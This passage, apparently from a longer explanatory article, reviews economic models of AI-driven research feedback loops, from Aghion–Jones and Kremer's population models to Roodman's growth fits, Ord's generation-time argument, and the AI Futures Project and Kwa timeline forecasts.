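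Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made bottlenecks central to the theory in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues regard that paper as the start of the economics of self-improving AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones divided production into many tasks and studied what happens as machines take over more of them. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks eventually hold back growth, however quickly the others improve. The three economists therefore emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

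*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this approach to AI research. Tadepalli objects that the Jones equation treats better AI as if it were just more researchers. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because a weak system may be unable to do some tasks at all.

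His model separates two kinds of improvement in AI. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed. He also assumes that more work on one task only partly makes up for less work on another, to a degree measured by a parameter σ between 0 and 1.

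Growth can't become explosive if AI only becomes more efficient or only learns new tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks. Even unlimited AI labour would then raise research output at most fourfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100-fold. Now suppose AI keeps learning new tasks but never becomes more efficient, and the developer's computers supply ten times as much labour as its human researchers. Output can never exceed 11 times what the people could produce on their own, because each new task spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

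An explosion in this model requires two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

Each ratio is a trend divided by the growth of the inputs behind it, as in the calculation of r from past data. If the ratios differ, the smaller one determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

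Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than some length and that this length grows as fast as the horizon. He then uses the time that skilled people need for the tasks in METR's test suite to estimate how much work lies beyond each length. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power.

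The central estimates of the two ratios are 3.45 for capability returns and 1.07 for efficiency returns. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of cases.

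The efficiency result is sensitive to how research input is measured. Tadepalli uses the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, and leaves out the computing power used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include that computing power and assume research effort has tripled every year. With that figure, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be 0.84, and the central estimate would no longer imply explosive growth.

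In the model, doing better work within a single task is still equivalent to doing more of it, so an AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient AI. The model also cannot describe fully automated research, because some tasks always remain for people.

Ord criticises the same substitution, L = C·A, for nearly the opposite reason. He calls the resulting model something of a lower bound, because developers could make AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. The criticisms are compatible because Ord is discussing AI that can already do research as well as people can. Before then, Tadepalli's objection applies, and counting copies of the AI overstates how much research they can do.

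### Rapidly improving algorithms without broader abilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The research loop depends only on the narrow capabilities, so even a lasting acceleration in algorithmic efficiency may do little to improve the others.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the feedback exponent m must be high enough to offset any decline in how much they benefit from better algorithms. Suppose m is 1.1, so efficiency accelerates, but the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency falls by 0.2% with each 1% rise in efficiency. Then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capability slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster. This could happen if broad abilities depend on data that developers cannot easily obtain, such as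 records of how experienced people do their jobs.

The choice of measure can create a similar gap. Ord compares METR's time horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. If a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test suite, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. An explosion in the time horizon would therefore be weak evidence of an explosion in intelligence.

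### Ord's objection to the finite date

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^m, A reaches infinity at a finite date if m is greater than 1. Ord shows that this result depends on the simplifying assumptions that the speed of progress is a power of A and that each improvement speeds up research immediately.

#### Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity

Suppose that A measures the number of AI researchers, and that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. Then:

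dA/dt = A·log(A)

With this equation, A grows to its square over each period of a fixed length. Starting from 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date.

To find out whether a growth equation dA/dt = f(A) reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time that A spends at each level:

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level of A upwards without limit

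The sum is finite for A^1.1 and infinite for A·log(A). Ord accepts that this is a minor correction on its own. Few functions lie between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity, and slightly more duplicated effort would push progress out of that range.

#### Generation time

Ord's more important point is about generation time, his term for how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. A better training method speeds up research only after the developer has trained a new model with it, which can take months.

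If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting at 1 with time measured in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If the gains instead arrive once a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five years. It never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total.

A process made of separate steps can therefore reach infinity at a finite date only if it fits infinitely many steps into a finite time. Ord's singularity theorem states that this happens if and only if both of these conditions hold:

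- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains in A add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. If the nth trip around the loop takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so A never reaches infinity in finite time, even if every trip multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is about a century, and A reaches infinity by then even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to it.

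The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. He supposed that AI systems had taken over the work of making computers faster. Each time computer speed doubles, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, at which point speed is infinite.

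Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could keep shrinking towards zero. Manufacturing a new generation of chips and training a model both take time. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that manages its own prompts and tools. But those loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out quickly.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result for the Jones equation itself. They prove that if each improvement adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, A stays finite at every date, whatever the returns to research. The proof requires the delay to apply to all of the feedback, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements take effect at once.

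#### What remains of the explosion

Ord's argument refutes forecasts that take the predicted date of infinite progress literally. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues instead treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down.

A fixed generation time doesn't change the threshold for acceleration. Growth is still super-exponential if the gain per step rises more than in proportion to A. In Li and colleagues' model with a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, A takes about as long to rise from 100 to 10,000 as from 10,000 to 100 million.

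The continuous equation may also stay accurate for a long time. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, the first doubling takes nearly 12 months and each later one is 7% shorter than the one before. If the generation time is three months, A has risen about a millionfold by the time its doubling time falls to three months.

A lower limit on the generation time would also keep speed from becoming infinite after four years in Solomonoff's example, but growth would still be very fast. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. By the end of the fifth year, speed has risen about 260,000-fold, compared with less than sixfold if it had kept doubling every two years.

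Ord considers it plausible that real progress would follow a similar path. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, settle into much faster exponential growth once the generation time could fall no further, and eventually level off. He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without explosive growth. If AI made research a constant ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade.

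## Explosive growth models tested against long-run population and economic data

In *Doomsday*, the best-known forecast of explosive growth, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The world's population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

### The 1960 population forecast

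Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different from other animals because they communicate. They reasoned that a larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, so its growth rate should rise with its size.

They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, left out any that seemed to be copies of others, and fitted this formula:

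N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the fitted date, 2026.87 plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7%. Because the exponent is close to 1, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the notation of the previous section, the feedback exponent m is about 2.

The predicted date also seemed stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the forecast required extrapolating only 4% beyond the record.

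The population estimates in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, make it possible to check the formula against the next three decades.

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
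| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | | |

Growth rates showed that the formula was failing well before the population totals did. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The formula's total for 1990 was only slightly too low, but its total for the start of 2026 is 205 billion people.

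It is unclear how seriously anyone should have taken the date. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported the equations as earnest, while Kremer presumes the conclusion was a joke. The forecast depended on past growth continuing, and its authors wanted governments to prevent that through a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children.

Fertility then fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Some governments restricted births, most famously China's, but fertility also fell where governments left the decision to parents. Economists have several explanations for why fertility falls as incomes rise. For example, when wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children, and they may choose to have fewer children and educate them for longer. The 1960 formula has no term for this damping loop, in which technology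 raises incomes, higher incomes reduce fertility, and population grows more slowly.

### Kremer's model of population and technology

Kremer put the reasoning behind the 1960 forecast into an economic model. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = g × population

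Here g is research productivity per person. Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. Population then grows in proportion to technology, which gives:

growth rate of population = g/(1 − α) × population

The constant α is the elasticity of output with respect to population, with land held fixed. As in the 1960 formula, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

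If technology instead improved at a pace unrelated to population, large populations would grow no faster than small ones. Kremer tested the two possibilities on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. For each additional billion people, population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and the fitted line implied almost no growth for a very small population, as the model predicts. The line explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave more weight to longer periods, whose average growth rates are less noisy.

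Kremer also found a test that does not use the world population curve. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more technology, the larger regions should have advanced faster, since they could support more people from the start. By 1500 the order of technological development matched the order of land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania was fourth, lacking boomerangs and bone tools, and Flinders Island was last, since its people had died out. Kremer calculates that this order would have a 1 in 120 chance of arising if technology were independent of initial population.

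That calculation assumes the order would be random without a population effect, although the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model matched the regions' ranking better than their estimated population densities. When Kremer set g to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, compared with the estimate he used of 0.36.

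The fuller version of Kremer's model includes falling fertility. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births can't keep up and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children and population growth slows. The feedback loop therefore ends the population explosion by making people richer. Kremer published the model 25 years after population growth had peaked, so it explains the slowdown only after the fact.

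A standard test on Kremer's weighted data found little evidence that the relationship between population and growth had broken down in 1970. Kremer still considered the slowdown in growth different from earlier dips, because he attributed it to higher income, while the earlier ones followed wars, epidemics or tyranny.

### Roodman's forecast for world output

Falling fertility does not necessarily prevent an explosion in economic output, since output also depends on technology and capital. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an explosive equation to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In simplified form it is:

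growth rate of GWP = s·GWP^B + δ + random shocks

The constant s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is, and δ covers depreciation and other steady influences. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The feedback exponent m is 1 + B.

The shocks represent events such as epidemics and wars, whose effects can last for centuries. In one simulated history, growth explodes by 3000 BC, perhaps because someone invented the wheel earlier. In others, it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

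Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019 and give a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Other starting dates and spacings between observations give median dates from 2041 to 2060. Population data alone give 2175. Under the equation, growth is almost certain to explode eventually, but Roodman does not expect infinite output. He interprets the result as a sign that growth may accelerate again or the economy may collapse.

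#### Why the equation explodes

Economists usually use models in which growth settles at a steady rate. In Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s, technology and the workforce grow at constant rates set outside the model. Roodman shows that if all inputs instead depend on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the inputs either explode or dwindle.

He illustrates the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, labour, capital and skills each grow by the amount of output. If technology stays the same, output doubles each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If technology grows by the same amount as the other inputs, it also makes them more productive, and output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764.

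One of his simulations includes a version of the fertility decline. As technology improves, a given amount of output adds fewer people but more education. Output still explodes, because skills, capital and technology keep growing. He chose the strength of these effects for illustration, so the simulation shows only that falling fertility may not be enough to stop an explosion.

#### How well the forecast fits

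Most of the historical values lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But Roodman had fitted the equation to those same values. In a harder test, he compared each value with simulations based only on earlier data. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied. Since 1960, growth has been slower than the model implies.

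Adding data from 2001 to 2019 also moves the median date in Roodman's forecast from 2031 to 2047. The predicted explosion was therefore about 31 years away in 2000 and still about 28 years away in 2019. With the economist Brad De Long's GWP estimates up to 2000 instead, the median date was 2022.

The forecast could be shown wrong well before 2047. A simpler curve that Roodman drew through the same data reaches $500 trillion (in 1990 dollars) in 2037. World output was about $74 trillion in 2019, so it would have to grow by about 11% a year on average to match the curve. Between 2000 and 2019, it grew by less than 4% a year.

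### Doubts about the ancient data

All these fits rely on estimates for periods when nobody counted the world's population or measured its output. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* calls most premodern growth data extremely unreliable, including Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC. Garfinkel agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this rise continued an older explosive trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well.

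Kremer's population figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, and many later ones draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Roodman uses uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. For many dates before 1500, he had population estimates but no income estimates, so he assumed that income per person rose along with population, and part of his early output series therefore depends on an assumption about how growth works.

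Roodman tested whether errors in the early data could change his result. Lowering the early values moved the median date to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. This suggests that his result holds up if the early estimates are all too high or all too low. The test provides less evidence about whether growth sped up gradually or in a few separate jumps, which is what Garfinkel disputes.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). A commenter on his post, whose estimate of B matches Roodman's, replies that any positive B still leads to infinity. That is correct, but it does not show that one equation with a constant B describes all of history. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

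A single transition would explain why growth was above Roodman's forecast in the nineteenth century and has been below it since 1960. If there was only one such transition, history provides little basis for dating another acceleration, though it would still show that the growth rate can change dramatically.

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion driven by computing. He used recent economic statistics, which avoid the problem of ancient data. In his model, growth explodes only if computers can easily replace other inputs. If they were doing so, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise. He concluded that an explosion was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, and such signs might appear only after AI had become a large part of the economy. His result is therefore weak evidence about a research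 loop that is still mostly inside AI companies.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

The population loop weakened when extra output stopped leading to more people. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. A company that earns more can buy more computers and run more AI workers on them. Families may want fewer children as they get richer, but a company has no reason to want fewer workers just because it is richer.

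*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of his colleagues, explains how this fits with the steady growth of the past century. In models like the Jones equation from the previous section, steady population growth produces only steady economic growth, so these models do not predict that growth would accelerate after 1880. Growth can accelerate in them if higher output increases the population, or if machines can replace people in producing ideas.

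Kremer's estimates give a rough idea of how strong the restored loop might be. He assumed that in rich economies technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and combined this with the long-run population data. In the Jones equation, his results correspond to λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so the returns to research, r, are 2. This is well above the threshold of 1, but Kremer counts the whole population as potential inventors. The number of professional researchers grew faster than the population in the twentieth century, so counting only them would lower r. His figures also describe technology across the economy, which may respond to research differently from AI algorithms.

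Even if AI workers could replace people, so that falling fertility no longer slowed growth, other damping loops might. Roodman points out that new technology takes time to spread, that growth may use up natural resources and that people change their behaviour when conditions change. In one simulation, he added a stock of resources that production depletes and nature slowly replenishes. Output still rises explosively, but this quickly exhausts the resources, and output falls to almost nothing. The simulation holds depletion per unit of output fixed, although people would probably try to reduce it as resources ran out.

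AI workers also need chips, electricity and data centre sites. A shortage of any of these may have little effect on past data but become decisive at a larger scale. In 1960, the world population curve gave little indication of how far fertility would fall as poor countries became richer. Countries that were already rich, where families were smaller, provided better evidence. AI forecasters could likewise study the companies that have automated the most research to see which constraints appear first.

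## AI forecasts compared with and without the research loop

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is a forecast without the research loop. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when a developer could afford it. In her model, spending and algorithmic progress follow schedules that she set in advance, so AI never affects the speed of its own development. Her median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes its own model and earlier ones.

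In 2023 Tom Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the training requirement but made both schedules respond to automation. He split research on chips and software into many tasks. As AI improves, it takes over more of these tasks, which adds to research effort. A version of the Jones equation converts that effort into algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency multiplied by computing power gives effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do next. With Davidson's settings, the forecast was that AI would be able to do almost everything people can by 2040.

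The ten-year gap between Cotra's and Davidson's dates can't be attributed to the loop alone, because their models differed in other ways too. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his model with newer data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new data therefore moved the date by about as much as that ten-year gap. To measure the loop's effect, a forecaster has to run one model with and without it, or at least work out how strong the loop is in each model.

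### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

One of the forecasting models behind the scenario projected METR's time horizon forward until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that raises a company's output as much as if all its coders were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. The model included the research loop, in which AI speeds up research as it improves. It also let the time horizon grow super-exponentially for reasons unrelated to the loop. With median parameters, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was super-exponential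 and in September 2028 if it was exponential.

In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the super-exponential curve has little support in theory or data. Such a curve also makes the forecast depend little on how capable AI is now. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 50 months, whether today's AI can do 15-minute tasks or 4-hour tasks.

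The AI Futures Project defends the curve on theoretical grounds. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date, which an exponential curve never does. By this argument, the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential, but the doublings need not be getting shorter already, and the group accepts that the change could instead come as a sudden jump.

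Separately, the curve on the graph that originally accompanied the scenario contained an error, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. METR's time horizon for 80% success has since grown at 1.04 times the pace of a correctly calculated central curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one on the graph.

#### How the model overstated the loop

The AI Futures Project later found that its model had left out diminishing returns. The model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the Jones equation, most of the extra growth fades as ideas get harder to find.

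Suppose efficiency would double every year without AI, β is 0.5, and AI permanently doubles the speed of research. After five years, efficiency would have risen 32-fold without AI and 106-fold with it. Under the assumption in the *AI 2027* model, it would have risen 1,024-fold. The 106-fold rise is already close to the limit in this example, because AI can never make efficiency more than four times as high as it would have been otherwise.

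### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new version takes the growth of human staff and computing power as given, but calculates algorithmic efficiency and two AI research skills within the model. These skills are coding, which makes experiments quicker to run, and research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from the results.

The model divides AI progress into three stages. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, and the model simulates whether it reaches superintelligence quickly, slowly or only after developers add more computing power.

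With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about three years later than the exponential version of the old model and five years later than the super-exponential one. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI on research before full coding automation | 2 years |
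| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and human staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as a research input | 1 year |

The weaker loop is the largest single item. It combines the correction for diminishing returns with lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. About half of the drop in those estimates came from fixing a programming error in the old model, and the rest came from a more cautious way of filling in the years between present AI and a superhuman coder.

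Even with a weaker loop, the date remained very uncertain. Thomas Kwa examined the model in METR's February 2026 research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, and found that a single parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier, so it affects the disputed super-exponential curve, not the strength of the research loop. In a similar check, Kokotajlo replaced the super-exponential curve with an exponential one, which delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030.

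The group also became less confident that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% more time than the one before if research taste is the only thing improving. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations.

Growing computing power can still make the later stages fast. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland uses judgement to raise these estimates to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

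### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Neither of the reasons for these changes directly involves the research loop. Both forecasters had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5, and Kokotajlo had also decided that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three.

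*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version has no explicit feedback loop and assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the part above 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival around May 2028.

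The full model, which includes the loop, gave similar results. This may be partly because a fitted trend in uplift already includes any effect AI had on research while the data accumulated. The AI Futures Project also began to state its forecasts as conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, but their predictions did not move closer together. When a commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed this out, the reply acknowledged that the gap in years had stayed about the same and called this somewhat concerning. Much of their disagreement is about parameters that nobody has measured well, so adding more structure to the model does little to resolve it.

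#### The November forecast

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

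The main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, the model overstated the loop's effect in 2025 but understated it in 2026.

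The update also roughly compares forecasts with and without further feedback. If the recent improvement in research taste continues in a straight line, with no additional acceleration, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty in the parameters. In the full model's simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The loop accounts for at most this difference of five to seven months, because those simulations usually also start with better research taste. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

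How much weight the revision deserves depends on an estimate that outsiders cannot check. METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the same blogger, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026, so the AI Futures Project was not alone in its surprise.

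### Grading the scenario's pace

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so its pace can be compared with events. In February 2026, co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

These averages include benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power, so they are weak evidence of whether the research loop was on schedule. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI had sped up research only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is some evidence of how useful AI is, but AI can earn a lot of money without doing much for AI research.

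Part of the shortfall arose because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of that year was therefore about the same as their original estimate for its beginning. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. This shift from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a year may reflect real acceleration, but some of it probably comes from different ways of estimating the speed-up.

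Evidence from actual research work, however, suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete internally with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The findings are compatible if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks well, but not if a large speed-up requires AI to complete long projects on its own.

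### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's objection to the AI Futures Model was that it had 33 parameters and depended too heavily on the time horizon, which he considers too poorly defined to settle the disputed curve. His own model has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon. He writes S for algorithmic efficiency; with A instead, the first equation is:

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

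This is the Jones equation with two additions. C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when f is 0.5, a staff of L people has twice as much labour for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ are the elasticities of research output with respect to labour and computing power.

The second equation determines the automated share:

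f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·A))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. With v at 0.35, near the middle of Kwa's range, each doubling of effective compute eventually automates about 22% of the work people still do.

Staff (L) and computing power (C) are exogenous. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Efficiency (A) and the share of tasks done by AI (f) are endogenous and form the loop. Higher efficiency lets AI do more tasks, so people can concentrate on fewer of them, and efficiency then rises faster.

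Kwa cautiously assumed that AI never automates all of the work, that extra output on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and that AI with exceptional research taste brings no separate benefit. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

#### Why the loop is weak in this model

The middle of Kwa's ranges implies a labour exponent α of about 0.21. Suppose AI goes from doing 35% of research tasks to doing 99% of them, while staff and computing power stay the same. The share left to people falls from 65% to 1%, so they have 65 times as much labour for each remaining task. Research output rises only about 2.4-fold (65^0.21), because experiments still need the same chips.

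The feedback exponent m shows why efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially. Adding up the paths by which efficiency affects the speed of research, as in the theory of several loops, gives:

m = 1 − β + α·v·f

With β at 0.65, the direct path contributes 0.35. The path through AI adds at most 0.21 × 0.35, or about 0.07, so m cannot exceed 0.42. Even with the values in Kwa's ranges that most favour acceleration (β = 0.3, α = 0.35 and v = 0.67), m reaches only about 0.93. The loop is therefore reinforcing throughout, but no values in these ranges make growth explosive unless staff or computing power itself grows explosively.

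In most of Kwa's simulations, efficiency still grows at least a thousandfold by 2035 because computing power keeps growing. With all parameters near the middle of their ranges and AI doing 35% of tasks at the start of 2026, his equations imply that research output rises about 600-fold by the start of 2035. Computing power contributes a factor of about 115, automation a factor of 3 and additional staff a factor of 1.8. Yearly growth in efficiency slows from 5-fold to about 2.5-fold over the same period.

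With the loop, the same equations predict that AI will reach 99% automation in the spring of 2033, slightly later than Kwa's median, which comes from sampling all the ranges. Fixing the automated share at 35% in the research equation, and changing nothing else, removes the loop because new automation no longer speeds up research. AI then reaches 99% automation around the start of 2034. The loop therefore brings the date forward by only about nine months, although it makes efficiency about four times as high by 2035.

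In Kwa's own tests, too, the date depends mainly on other things. It moves most when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster (a higher β) or when capability gains lead to less automation (a lower v). Labour's share of research matters little, since computing power and automated labour both grow quickly. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall, such as slower growth in computing power and staff from about 2030. His confidence therefore depends partly on investment that his model takes as given.

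### Davidson and Houlden's model of full automation

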